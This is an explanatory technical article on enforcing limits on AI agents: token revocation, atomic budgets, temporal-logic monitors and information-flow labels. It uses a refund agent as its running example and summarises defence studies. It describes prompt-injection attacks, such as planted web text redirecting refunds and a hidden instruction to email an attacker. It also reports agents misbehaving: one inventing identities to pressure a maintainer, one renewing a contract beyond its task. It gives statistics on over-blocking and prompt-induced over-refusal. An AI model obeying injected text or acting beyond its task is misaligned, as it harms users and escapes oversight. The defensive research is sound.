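The OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026) records 81 votes for the AuthZEN interface and one against. A programme to certify that products conform to it is still in development, according to the foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group* overview page. An enterprise can therefore use token exchange and AuthZEN today, but anything it builds on the rest may need changes later.

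### Text can inform an action but not authorise it

The refund can be wrong even when every token is valid, because the agent reads text that strangers wrote. A supplier's web page might contain the sentence "Refunds for this model go to the recall account below." The sentence may be accurate, and the agent may reasonably mention it to the representative, but a web page can't authorize payment to a new account. Surapani and colleagues treat such injected instructions as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which untrusted content leads the agent to use the user's authority.

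Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *AIRGuard*, built a guard around this distinction. It sits between the agent and its tools and handles each call in four steps:

1. It translates the call into a common form: the capability, the target, the expected effect, and the piece of content that most directly prompted the call.
2. It looks up the agent's authority, which lists who granted it, to whom, for which capabilities and targets, and for how long. Only the user's task, trusted policy or explicit consent can grant authority, so a grant issued by a web page is invalid.
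3. For sensitive actions, it estimates the risk, for example by inspecting a script before it runs.
4. It chooses one of seven responses, ranging from allow to block. A high risk estimate can make the response stricter, but a low one can't turn an action outside the agent's authority into an allowed one.

They tested the guard on two benchmarks. AgentTrap has 91 attacks, many of them hidden in add-on skills and helper scripts, and 50 harmless tasks. DTAP-150 has 100 malicious tasks and 50 harmless ones, in areas such as finance and law. Each cell below gives the result without the guard, then with it:

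| Agent's model | AgentTrap: attacks that succeeded | AgentTrap: harmless tasks completed | DTAP-150: attacks that succeeded | DTAP-150: harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9% → 3.3% | 88% → 84% | 18% → 6% | 94% → 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% → 5.5% | 88% → 84% | 7% → 1% | 90% → 72% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13.2% → 8.8% | 94% → 90% | 22% → 4% | 86% → 75% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7% → 9.9% | 94% → 94% | 27% → 3% | 90% → 78% |

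AIRGuard blocks most attacks, but it lowered the agents' completion rate on harmless tasks in DTAP-150 by 11 to 18 percentage points. A language model judge found clear over-blocking in 6% to 18% of the harmless tasks. With two rival defences, ARGUS and MELON, agents completed even fewer harmless tasks (42% to 60%) for roughly similar protection. However, the judge found clear over-blocking no more often with ARGUS than with AIRGuard.

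Putting AIRGuard's policy into the prompt without enforcing it lowered attack success from 22% to 17% with GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, and didn't reduce the completion of harmless tasks. Enforcing the policy lowered attack success to 4% but also blocked some harmless actions.

Some of AIRGuard's protection appears to block legitimate work along with the attacks. In one AgentTrap case, a script for adding slides also inserted a hidden note into a presentation. AIRGuard stopped the script because the agent had authority to read, write and reply but not to run programs, and the agent then gave up on the task. In another case, the attack was meant to produce a misleading ranking of vendors. AIRGuard refused to let the agent read the vendor file, and Qin and colleagues credit that refusal with disrupting the attack.

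More precise authority would help with over-blocking, but some attacks succeed because the guard doesn't recognise the decisive action as dangerous. This was the reason for 11 of the 17 attacks that succeeded despite the guard in the AgentTrap runs with the two GPT models. The refund agent depends less on such judgements because the shop can require that the money go back to the card that paid for the order, so no web page or email can redirect it.

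### Four results of a lookup

All these checks rely on looking things up, and a lookup can end in more ways than "found" and "not found". Song distinguishes four. Here they are for the total that the toaster customer has received in the past 30 days:

| Status | What happened | What the check should do |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The ledger returned a current total of $360 | Add $180, compare $540 with the $500 limit, and deny |
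| Empty match | The search worked and found no refunds | Use $0, but only if the ledger covers every refund |
| Lookup error | The ledger timed out | Leave the condition undecided and don't use $0 |
| Stale | The ledger returned $180, as of last night | Leave the condition undecided and fetch a newer total |

Suppose a program returns zero both when the ledger lookup finds no match and when the lookup fails. The customer who has already received $360 then gets another $180 whenever the ledger times out, because the check computes $0 + $180 and allows it. Failing closed on missing data does not catch this mistake, because the program has already replaced the missing total with zero.

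The empty match is the trickiest of the four. If the shop bought a competitor last month and the competitor's refunds are still in a separate ledger, a successful search of the shop's own ledger finds nothing for a customer who has already received $400. Song therefore has the people who write the rules decide, for each source, whether finding nothing counts as a "no". If required evidence is missing or stale, the agent must abstain or escalate, and name the missing item. The paper illustrates this with constructed examples, not a controlled experiment, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur in practice.

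Checking whether data is stale requires a timestamp and a maximum age. One of Song's templates allows telemetry, the automatic readings from running systems, to be up to 15 minutes old. The refund total can be out of date after even one minute if another agent has just paid the same customer.

Identity checks have the same four cases. Not finding a token in a list of cancelled tokens rules out cancellation only if the search worked and the list is up to date.

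### Authority that was valid a moment ago

Suppose the representative logs in at 14:00 and gets a token that lasts 30 minutes. At 14:01, her manager suspends her. How long can her agent keep issuing refunds?

Her agent could keep issuing refunds after her suspension for much longer than the six minutes that a transaction token lasts. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the old token to the new one, so cancelling the old one doesn't generally cancel the new one. Tulshibagwale and colleagues forbid the token service from accepting an expired token, but make checking for early cancellation optional. If the shop skips that check, the service can keep issuing transaction tokens until 14:30, and the last of them works until almost 14:36, nearly 35 minutes after her suspension.

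The remedy is to check authority again at the moment of execution. Oswal and Cadeddu's system consults a kill switch on every authorisation, so a suspension takes effect at the agent's next action instead of when a credential expires. This lookup has to be fast because it runs on every request. Song also rechecks permissions at every handoff. Rechecking matters most after a long wait, such as when a refund sits in a queue overnight until a manager approves it. A separate check must confirm that the approval applies to the exact order and amount. A gap remains between the last check and the payment, but the payment service can make it very short by doing that check immediately before it pays.

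The shop needs both to stop the agent and to revoke its authority. OpenAI warns that ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, while revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

Replay is a different problem because somebody uses genuine authority twice. If an attacker copies a transaction token from a log file and resubmits it within its six-minute lifetime, the signature is still valid. The draft therefore forbids logging complete tokens. A service can also remember each `txn` number until the token expires and refuse a second request that uses it. Tulshibagwale and colleagues say this gives very strong protection but isn't always feasible. If the shop runs two payment servers that share no memory, each will accept the same token once and the customer will get $360. A legitimate retry after a network failure also looks exactly like a replay, so the payment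 service should return the result of the first attempt rather than an error.

A request can also be current, unique and correctly signed but fall outside the agent's task. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew the subscription so that it can continue its work. The vendor and the amount may be within the rules, but the renewal is a new contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. OpenAI proposes tying the agent's authority to its task and requiring independent approval for anything beyond it.

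Checking purpose requires a record of what the task includes. For the toaster ticket, that record could list one order, one customer and the card used to pay. A $60 refund on a different order from the same customer would pass every check on identity, ownership and amount, but the enforcement point should still refuse it because the ticket is about order 8812.

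## Cumulative limits across many actions

Suppose the refund agent works through twelve tickets in one afternoon and refunds $150 on each. Every refund goes to the right customer, is for the order named in the ticket, and is under $200. The agent has still paid out $1,800, although the shop lets the representative refund at most $1,000 a day. The seventh refund takes the total to $1,050 and should have failed, but a check that uses only the details of that refund would pass it, just as it passed the sixth. The check also needs the total already refunded that day.

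### Rules that depend on the path

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, write such a rule as a function with four inputs:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity, P is its path (the trace of the steps it has completed), s\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a record that all the company's agents share. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule, which is always 0 or 1 for a spending limit.

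Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores P and Σ, so it treats the seventh refund the same as the first. A prompt instruction to stop at $1,000 doesn't evaluate proposals, so it isn't a case of this function.

A budget is one of the simplest path-dependent rules. If c₁ to cₙ are the costs of the actions so far, c\* is the cost of the proposed action and B is the budget, the action may go ahead only if

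c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ + c\* ≤ B

If every call has to pass this test, Hoare's loop rule guarantees that the total never exceeds B, provided that nothing else changes the total in the meantime. Kaptein and colleagues propose keeping a few running values per task and updating them after each action, so that the software doesn't need to reread the whole trace at each step.

A limit of ten emails per run depends only on what this agent has done, so it can be checked from P alone. The $500 customer limit and the $1,000 daily limit also depend on refunds by other agents, so they need Σ. Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies to ignore Σ, which may be true in general but is a bad assumption for monetary limits.

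### What one action costs

The same inequality can limit things other than money, but somebody has to decide what each action costs:

| What accumulates | Cost of one action | A mistake that defeats the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The amount refunded | Accepting a negative amount, which lowers the total |
| Records read | The number of customer records returned | Counting a search that returns 5,000 records as one |
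| Messages sent | The number of recipients | Counting an email to 300 people as one message |
| Permissions acquired | Each permission the agent doesn't already hold | Counting only the permissions granted in this session |

Nobody knows how many records a search will return until it has run. The enforcement point can cap the search at, say, 50 records, count all 50 toward the agent's limit beforehand, and then correct the count to the number actually returned.

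The permissions an agent holds form a set, so a cumulative limit caps the size of that set rather than a running total. Suppose an agent asks for access to one more shared folder every day. Each request is modest, but after 40 days the agent can read 40 folders. If H is the set of permissions it holds, p is the one it wants and B is the limit, the rule is |H ∪ {p}| ≤ B, where the bars mean the number of items in the set. Unlike a sent email, access to a folder can be given up, which makes room for another. However, the agent may have copied the folder's contents first, so the limit on records read is still needed.

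### Three requests at once

Suppose the representative's refunds for the day total $820, and three sub-agents working for her each request a $90 refund at the same moment. Each check reads $820, computes $910 and allows the refund. The three payments then bring the total to $1,090.

The arithmetic in every check was correct, and the figure it used was accurate when read, but that figure was out of date before the payments went through.

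The solution is to make the test and the addition a single indivisible step, which programmers call an atomic operation. In a database it can be one statement:

```
UPDATE budgets
SET    held = held + 90
WHERE  owner = 'representative-41'
AND    day = today
AND    spent + held + 90 <= 1000
```

The database locks the row during each update, so the requests run one at a time. One request raises the total to $910 and the next raises it to $1,000. For the last request, the condition is false and the database changes nothing, which the enforcement point treats as a refusal. It also refuses if the row is missing, so the check fails closed.

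This also repairs the loop argument, because the reservations from all agents now form one sequence, and no step in it can take the total over the limit.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested this race with agents that spend money on calls to language models. Sub-agents that ran in parallel without a lock overspent in all 30 runs. They never overspent with any of three more careful designs, one of which was an ordinary counter with a lock. Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of agents exceeding their budgets, from 21 software projects, and found this race in 11 incidents. The reports come from public GitHub issues that Khan selected because something had gone wrong, so they show that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

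Khan's own solution uses the programming language Rust to prevent code from copying a budget or spending it twice. A program with the race then fails to compile, so nobody has to remember the lock. This works only within a single program, and the shop's agents may run on several machines, so the shop still needs the database statement.

Kaptein and colleagues describe an implementation from a company where at least two of them work. It keeps Σ with "eventual consistency", meaning that an update may take a while to reach every copy. They accept that the implementation may miss violations when many agents act at once, though three agents are enough for it to miss a budget violation.

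### Reserve, commit, release

The database statement doesn't pay anyone. It reserves $90, and what happens to the reservation depends on the payment service's response:

- If the service confirms the payment, the enforcement point commits the reservation by moving $90 from `held` to `spent`.
- If the service rejects the payment, the enforcement point releases the reservation by subtracting $90 from `held`.
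- If the service doesn't answer, the $90 stays in `held`.

The last case is the difficult one because a request can time out either before the payment service receives it or after the service has paid and its reply gets lost. If the shop releases the $90 and the payment did go through, the day's total is $90 too low and the agents can overspend by that much. If the shop sends the request again instead, the customer may get $180.

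*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a research system that handles this case for agents in general. Before contacting an outside service, the system records what it intends to do and reserves any limited authority the action will use. If it crashes before learning the result, it marks the outcome as unknown. It doesn't treat a missing reply as proof that nothing happened, and it doesn't blindly repeat the call. If the service provides a way to look up a receipt, the system can use the receipt to determine the outcome.

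The shop can do the same by querying the payment service with the transaction number. Until it gets an answer, it should count the $90 as spent. The total may then be too high for a while, which could delay a legitimate refund, but it is never too low. Reservations shouldn't expire automatically after ten minutes, because the customer may already have the money.

The release step also needs protection, because an agent that could call it could refund $90, release the reservation and repeat this all day. Only the enforcement point should be able to commit or release a reservation, and each reservation should have its own number so that the enforcement point can't release it twice.

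Reserving money for a refund is fairly easy because the amount is fixed in advance. But the price of a call to a language model depends on how much the model writes, so Khan's software reserves a cautious estimate before each call and returns what the call didn't use. By default, it reserves four to six times the actual cost, so it may refuse a call that the budget could have covered. A more precise method reserves close to the actual cost but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. Neither method is reliable for reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the limit on output length doesn't cover.

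### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

With $820 spent, $180 remains for the three sub-agents. The shop could leave it in a shared pool or give each sub-agent a fixed share of $60. With fixed shares, the shop would refuse all three $90 requests, even though it has enough money for two.

The pool pays two customers, but it is less safe if a sub-agent malfunctions. One faulty sub-agent could use up the whole $180, whereas a fixed share would limit it to $60. Sub-agents with their own shares also don't compete for the same database row. That competition hardly matters for a few refunds an hour, so the shop should use the pool and perhaps cap how much any one sub-agent can take from it. Fixed shares make more sense when sub-agents make thousands of small purchases of roughly equal size.

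*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows why a company can't pass on budgets the way it passes on permissions. The algebra combines the rules of a parent agent and a child agent by keeping the stricter version of each. The child gets only the tools that both sets of rules allow, needs human approval if either set requires it, and can spend no more than the smaller of the parent's remaining budget and its own cap. This ensures attenuation, meaning that a child never has more authority than its parent.

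With several children, however, the rule for budgets fails. If each of the three sub-agents has a cap of $200, each gets the smaller of $180 and $200, which is $180. Together they can spend $540. Tripathi and colleagues therefore add a conservation rule:

b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + b₃ ≤ B

Here b₀ is what the parent keeps, b₁ to b₃ are the children's budgets, and B is what the parent had left. If every agent that creates children follows this rule, no branch of the tree can spend more than its parent gave it. The proof assumes atomic reservations, since otherwise two children could reserve the same dollars.

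They compared their system with ordinary role permissions and lists of allowed tools, on 1,936 actions:

| | Permissions and allowlists | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened on rule-breaking actions | 67.1% | 94.8% |
| Intervened on legitimate actions | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Median time per check | 38 ms | 71 ms |

The system intervened in all 58 cases where an agent was about to exceed a budget or rate limit. An intervention could be a refusal, a redirection or a request for approval. But the team wrote the test cases itself and says it still has to test parallel delegation, so these results are little evidence of how the system would handle three sub-agents competing for $180.

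An implementation can also get the subtraction wrong. In *Concordat* (2026), a system for running language-model agents, a parent agent that delegates work to a child also transfers part of its budget, which the system deducts from the parent's allowance. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $180 could give a child −$500 and end up with $680. The next version required every amount to be zero or more. The shop's enforcement point needs the same test, because a model could pass −90 as an argument instead of 90.

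### Whose total, and over what period

If the shop keeps a separate total for each session, an agent's total returns to zero when it starts a new session. Keeping a total for each agent has the same problem, because every new sub-agent starts from zero. The shop should therefore attach the daily limit to the representative, since all of these agents act on her authority.

Choosing a key for the customer limit is harder. If the limit is attached to the account, a customer can get another $500 by opening a second account with a different email address. Attaching it to the payment card would prevent this, but a family that shares a card would share one limit. Attaching it to the delivery address could put everyone in an apartment building under one limit. The shop could use all three keys, refusing the refund if the account or card is over the limit and asking a person if only the address is.

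Each refund then has to stay within several limits at once, including the representative's. The enforcement point should make all the reservations in one database transaction, which either completes in full or changes nothing. Otherwise, a refund that passes the customer limit but fails the daily limit could leave $90 reserved against the customer even though the refund was never issued.

Agents may also split actions without bad intent. If the enforcement point refuses a $270 refund because it exceeds the $200 approval threshold, the model may issue two refunds of $135 to help the customer. The threshold should therefore apply to the total refunded on an order, not to each call.

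Deliberately splitting actions to stay under the thresholds is more worrying. Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents don't do this. They call the assumption reasonable for current agents, but fragile, and list the problem as unsolved. The assumption looks even more fragile after AISI's test, in which an agent invented several identities to pressure a software maintainer. That agent wasn't trying to get around a budget, but false identities would work just as well against a per-account limit.

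The shop also has to decide what "a day" means. The database statement above uses calendar days, so the agents could refund $1,000 at 23:55 and another $1,000 at 00:05. Any limit that resets at a fixed time allows up to twice the budget in a short period around the reset.

A rolling 24-hour limit prevents this, but the store must keep the date and time of every refund so that each one stops counting after 24 hours. The limit can also be inconvenient. A representative who issues $1,000 in refunds at 16:00 on Monday can't issue another until 16:00 on Tuesday.

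Neither version stops losses that stay within the daily limit. An agent that wrongly refunds $1,000 every day will cost the shop $30,000 in 30 days. A second limit of, say, $10,000 a month would stop it after ten days.

### Where to keep the totals

A stateless decision point, such as the core of Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, risks relying on a stale total. It also can't reserve part of the limit for an action it has allowed, so it could receive a correct total of $820 three times and return "allow" each time.

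The simplest solution is to let the decision point check everything else, then have the enforcement point make the reservation immediately before the payment. If the reservation fails, the refund doesn't go ahead, even if the decision point approved it. The decision point stays stateless, and only one small table needs to store state.

The agent must have no way to edit that table. It shouldn't have a tool for changing budgets, but a general database tool could be just as dangerous if the table is in the same database, because an agent with write access could set `spent` to zero. The agent's own notes can't replace the table, since the model may leave out a refund when it summarises a long conversation.

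The table also has to record every refund, including those that people make. If the representative refunds $300 by hand and the staff system doesn't record it there, her agents can still issue $1,000, for a total of $1,300. A nightly comparison with the shop's payment ledger would reveal the missing refund, but only after the money had been paid out.

### Limits that are known before the run

A running total stops an agent when it reaches the limit. A manager may also want to know the worst case before approving a run. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, prove such a bound for a set of connected tasks. In each attempt at a task, an agent does some work and a separate check accepts or rejects it. If a task uses up its attempts, the system can send the work back to an earlier task and restore the attempts of that task and everything that depends on it. They call this a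 repair round, and the bound is

total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ)

where R is the maximum number of repair rounds and m₁ to mₖ are the attempts allowed for each task. Suppose the shop allows two attempts to investigate a claim, three to issue the refund and four to write to the customer, with two repair rounds. The most it can get is 3 × 9 = 27 attempts.

The difficulty in the proof is that a repair round restores attempts that the agents have already used. However, each repair also uses up one of the R rounds, which are never restored. Since both the number of rounds and the attempts within each round are limited, the run must end.

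This works only if all the tasks share one count of repair rounds. If each task had its own count, two tasks could send work back to each other forever. The proof also assumes that every call to an agent or a check eventually finishes, and that no task waits for a person's approval.

The theorem limits the number of attempts, not the amount refunded, and an agent can make many tool calls in one attempt. If the shop also allowed only one refund of up to $200 per attempt, the worst case would be 27 × $200 = $5,400. That is more than five times the representative's daily limit, so the shop still needs the running total.

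Bhardwaj and colleagues also prove that if a run may last W seconds and its check may take G seconds, the whole run ends within W + G seconds. Their software sets G equal to W by default, so a run with a one-hour limit could take two hours. They reserve part of W so that an agent that runs out of time can record what it has done.

Tripathi and colleagues apply the same idea to spending. An action may go ahead only if the budget covers the money already spent, the cost of the action and the cost of saving a usable result. Their system can approximate this by making the agent save its work once it has spent a certain share of the budget. In their test, 18 of 44 runs that exhausted an ordinary budget had saved nothing, compared with none of 44 under their system. They didn't fully test the quality of the saved work. The refund agent could use a similar rule to keep one tool call in reserve,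 so that it can always email the customer about a refund it has made.

A limit in a configuration file may have no effect. Bhardwaj and colleagues found this in their own software after finishing their proofs. All 69 of their agent loops declared a time limit, but the software checked it only between attempts. One loop with a limit of 120 seconds ran for more than 300, until an unrelated default stopped it. The limits were also unrealistic, since 65 loops allowed 60 seconds for ten attempts and real agents took a median of 48 seconds for one. Nobody had noticed because the agent in the tests was a simple script that finished in 0.4 seconds.

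For each limit, they now ask which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it. The test for the daily refund limit sets the total to $820 and sends three $90 requests at once. If the total reaches $1,090, the limit isn't working.

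## Rules on the order of actions and the flow of data

Many of the shop's rules, unlike a running total of refunds, depend on the sequence of the agent's actions. Suppose the refund agent refunds $180 on order 8812 before looking the order up. It is allowed to make both calls, and neither exceeds a limit. But if the lookup shows that the shop cancelled the order last week and has already returned the money, the check came too late to prevent a second refund.

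Engineers often write rules about order in linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf), which is ordinary logic plus a few operators for time. Let `lookup` be true at any step where the agent calls look_up_order, and `refund` at any step where it calls issue_refund. "No refund before the order lookup" then becomes

(¬refund U lookup) ∨ G ¬refund

- ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or".
- A U B, "A until B", means that B happens at some step and A is true at every step before it.
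- G A, "always A", means that A is true at every step from here to the end of the trace.

The left half describes runs in which the agent looks up the order and issues no refund before the lookup. The right half describes runs with no refund at all. Without the right half, a run in which the agent only answers a question about delivery times would break the rule, because the agent never looks up the order.

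*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses the same pattern for "refund only after a policy check". As written, the shop's formula lets the agent refund every order once it has looked up any order. The shop needs a copy of the rule for each order, in which `lookup` means that the agent looked up that order and the database returned it.

### Satisfied, violated or still open

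A monitor has to judge a trace that is still growing. Its verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation obeys the rule, "violated" if none does, and "open" otherwise. To see all this at work, take a second rule, that an email to the customer follows every refund:

G (refund → F email)

The arrow means "if … then", and F A, "eventually A", means that A is true now or at some later step. Here is a short run under both rules:

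| Step | Action | No refund before lookup | Email after every refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email asking for a photo of the toaster | Open (would pass if the run ended here) | Open (would pass) |
| 2 | Look up order 8812 | Satisfied | Open (would pass) |
| 3 | Refund $180 | Satisfied | Open (would fail) |
| 4 | Email confirming the refund | Satisfied | Open (would pass) |

If the agent had requested the refund at step 2, it would have violated the lookup rule, since no later lookup can change which call came first. The enforcement point therefore adds the proposed call to the trace, evaluates the rule, and removes the call if the verdict is "violated". The agent can then do the lookup and request the refund again.

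The email rule is never permanently satisfied or violated during the run, because the agent could always issue another refund without sending the email, and it could always send a missing email next.

### ContrAgent

Xiao and colleagues built ContrAgent, which checks such formulas while an agent runs. After each action, it keeps only the part of each formula that the rest of the run has to satisfy, so checks don't get slower as the trace gets longer. When ContrAgent rejects a call, it sends the agent a message that identifies the rule and, where possible, the missing step.

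Each rule is an assume-guarantee contract. It pairs an assumption about the agent's environment (for example, that the policy service supplies valid authorisation data) with a guarantee about the agent (for example, that it refunds only within the authorised limit). ContrAgent rejects an event that permanently violates either one, but reports the two kinds of violation separately. If the policy service starts returning invalid data, the shop learns that it should repair the service and not the agent.

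They tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks with written procedures, using 40 tasks in each of seven domains and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025:

| | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
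| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

Putting the procedure in the prompt made the agent refuse too often, and this got worse as procedures got longer. With ten or more constraints, it completed only 18% of the permitted tasks. With a weaker version of the model, the prompt blocked 45% of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

The 98% is not a general catch rate, though. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from 23 models, the same contracts caught 75% of them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test, they caught 55%. The team attributes the misses to rules that the contracts didn't cover, not to misread events. (Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software ContrAgent grew out of.)

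Another of their experiments shows why order needs its own check. On τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark that scores only the final state of the database, OpenAI's o4-mini took an action before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of its successful telecom runs. The database ended up correct in these runs, so a check of the result alone would have passed them all.

### Checking calls against a plan

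Temporal rules work for refunds because every refund follows the same procedure, which the shop can write down in advance. A general office assistant gets a different task each time, so one alternative is to have a model write a plan for each task and then check the agent's calls against it.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) calls such a plan an intent graph. Each node specifies a goal, the tools the agent may use for it, and any limits on their arguments. An arrow from one node to another means the agent must finish the first before starting the second. The planning model gets only the user's request and the list of tools, so a malicious instruction in an email can't add anything to the plan. Ordinary code then checks each tool call in about six microseconds.

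In one task, a user asks who else is coming to a networking event. The plan contains calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains a hidden instruction to email an attacker. The agent tries to follow it, but the audit blocks the call because send_email isn't in the plan.

Shavit replayed recorded runs of GPT-4o from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attackers' instructions in emails, web pages and other tool results. These are the results on 76 tasks that played no part in the design:

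| What the audit checks | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks with a flagged call | Harmless tasks with a blocked call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tools in the plan | 10.2% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 3.3% | 40.4% | 31.1% |

The "flagged" column includes both blocked calls and calls that a reviewer might still allow. An audit that raises an alarm on 40% of harmless tasks is close to unusable. Checking the order of actions has the worst trade-off in the table, stopping another 2.2% of attacks while nearly doubling the share of harmless tasks with a blocked call. On the tasks used for development, it caused 26 of the 35 false alarms. The planning model predicts an order, but the agent often follows a different one that would have worked just as well. The shop's lookup rule is much less likely to have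 this problem because the shop requires that order.

One of two ways Shavit found to reduce the false alarms is to exempt tools that only read the user's own data, since an attack does its damage when the agent writes or sends something. With checks on tools and arguments, the exemption cut the share of harmless tasks with a blocked call from 16.2% to 8.8% without letting additional attacks through at the harmful step. Fetching a web page can't be exempt, because the address can carry data out.

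The other is to have a reasoning model review the flagged calls without seeing any tool results. Adding this review to the exemption cut the share of harmless tasks flagged from 27.6% to 21.1% and released none of the 226 flagged harmful calls. However, it lets a model make a verdict more lenient, and Shavit didn't test attacks written to persuade the reviewer.

The graph may not be worth the effort. A simpler defence built into AgentDojo has a model choose the relevant tools before the agent starts. It let 6.5% of attacks succeed and didn't reduce the number of tasks completed. The replays also come from an older agent that was easily misled by injections. In a small live pilot with GPT-5.2, none of 20 attacks succeeded even without a defence, so the audit could not lower the attack success rate.

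### Labels that follow the data

Temporal rules and plans put few limits on where the data in a permitted call comes from. For example, an agent that is allowed to read the fraud team's files and to email customers should still not email a customer what the fraud team has written about her.

Comparing text catches some of these data flows. In its AgentDojo replays, ContrAgent treated an email address as suspicious if it appeared in a tool result but not in the user's request. This cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1%. But the comparison fails once the model rewrites the information. For example, a summary of a fraud file may share no phrase with the original.

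Information-flow control doesn't try to trace phrases. It attaches a label to everything the agent reads and assumes that all of it influences everything the agent does next. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts, which are the set of people who may read the data and whether its source is trusted. When the agent has read both x and y, anything it produces gets the label

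readers = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

where ∩ means "in both sets". The result is untrusted if either source was. A tool may send data only if every recipient is in the run's set of readers. Engineers say that the label rises as it becomes stricter, even though the set of readers shrinks.

Suppose the shop gives the refund agent a tool for reading internal files. At 14:00, the check would let the agent email the customer "Your refund is on its way." At 14:01, the agent reads the fraud team's file on her, which only the fraud team and the representative may read. At 14:02, it tries to send the same email, and the check blocks it. The email contains nothing from the file, but software can't establish that the file didn't influence what the model wrote.

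The label keeps rising as the agent reads more:

| What the agent reads | Who may read it | Who may then receive its emails |
|---|---|---|
| Order 8812 | Courier, customer, fraud team, representative | Courier, customer, fraud team, representative |
| The customer's ticket | Customer, fraud team, representative | Customer, fraud team, representative |
| The fraud file | Fraud team, representative | Fraud team, representative |
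| The representative's private notes | Representative | Representative |

After reading the ticket, the agent can't ask the courier whether someone dropped the parcel. After reading the fraud file, it can't write to the customer, and after reading the private notes, it can't report its suspicions to the fraud team. Each restriction is reasonable on its own, but together they mean the agent can only write to its own representative.

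Reading more data can't make the label less restrictive, because an intersection never gains members. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves this and also shows that the label eventually stops rising. With n possible readers and k levels of trust, it can rise at most n + k − 1 times, which is five times for the shop's four readers and two levels. The agent may already be useless by then. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a related failure, "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

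Restrictions on untrusted data are an even bigger problem for the refund agent. Costa and colleagues give an example policy that allows consequential actions only when nothing untrusted has influenced them. Every refund begins with a customer's email, which is untrusted, so the agent could never issue a refund under that policy. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes the same pattern as a "low watermark" policy, where a single read from an untrusted website blocks a later write to the user's data.

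Microsoft's Agent Control Specification supports such labels. Its core is stateless, so the host tracks the sources and submits their labels with each call, according to the Agent Governance Toolkit. The manifest gives each tool a clearance, such as "internal" for send_email.

When one tool both reads and sends data, the check has to use the label that the run would have after the read. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside address in a single call. The run's label is still low when the call arrives, so a check against the current label allows it.

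### Getting work moving again

The simplest fix is to start a new run for each ticket, so that one customer's fraud file doesn't restrict the next customer's emails. Any notes the agent carries over have to keep the label. Within a run, several other methods can keep the label from rising or allow exceptions to its restrictions.

The software can keep sensitive data out of the model's context. Costa and colleagues' system, Fides, stores a restricted result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. The result's label then applies only to that argument, and the rest of the run keeps its lower label.

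If the agent needs to know something about the contents, a separate model with no tools can read them and return an answer in a fixed format. For the toaster, the question might be "Does the customer report damage?", with only "yes" or "no" allowed. The answer is still untrusted, but a policy may accept it because it carries only one bit of information. A dishonest customer could still use a false "yes" to get a refund. The format prevents her from choosing the amount or the card, but the other preconditions must guard against the false claim itself. This exception does not extend to free-text summaries. In *SPA* (2026), a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted, so an instruction in the email does not become trusted when a model paraphrases it.

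APPA, the system from Kravchenko and colleagues, also lets the agent read sensitive material in a temporary branch. Reading it raises the branch's label, but the main run's label doesn't rise if the agent abandons the branch or if policy allows the answer to come back under a lower label. A person or a rule with the right authority can instead approve one exact email. This doesn't lower the label, so the next email needs separate approval.

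These remedies make a large difference. With suitable policies, Fides stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo and completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with labels when both used GPT-4o. With OpenAI's o1, the gain was 16%. APPA completed 88% to 90% of its runs of 20 corporate workflows, with no successful attack in 600 runs. When Kravchenko and colleagues removed the branches, one of the three models they tested completed 56.5% of its runs. When they instead removed the suggested remedies, it completed 35%. No attacks succeeded in either case, so the labels alone kept the agent safe, but they also stopped most of its work. APPA's runs repeat the same 20 workflows, and the guarantees depend on correct descriptions of every tool.

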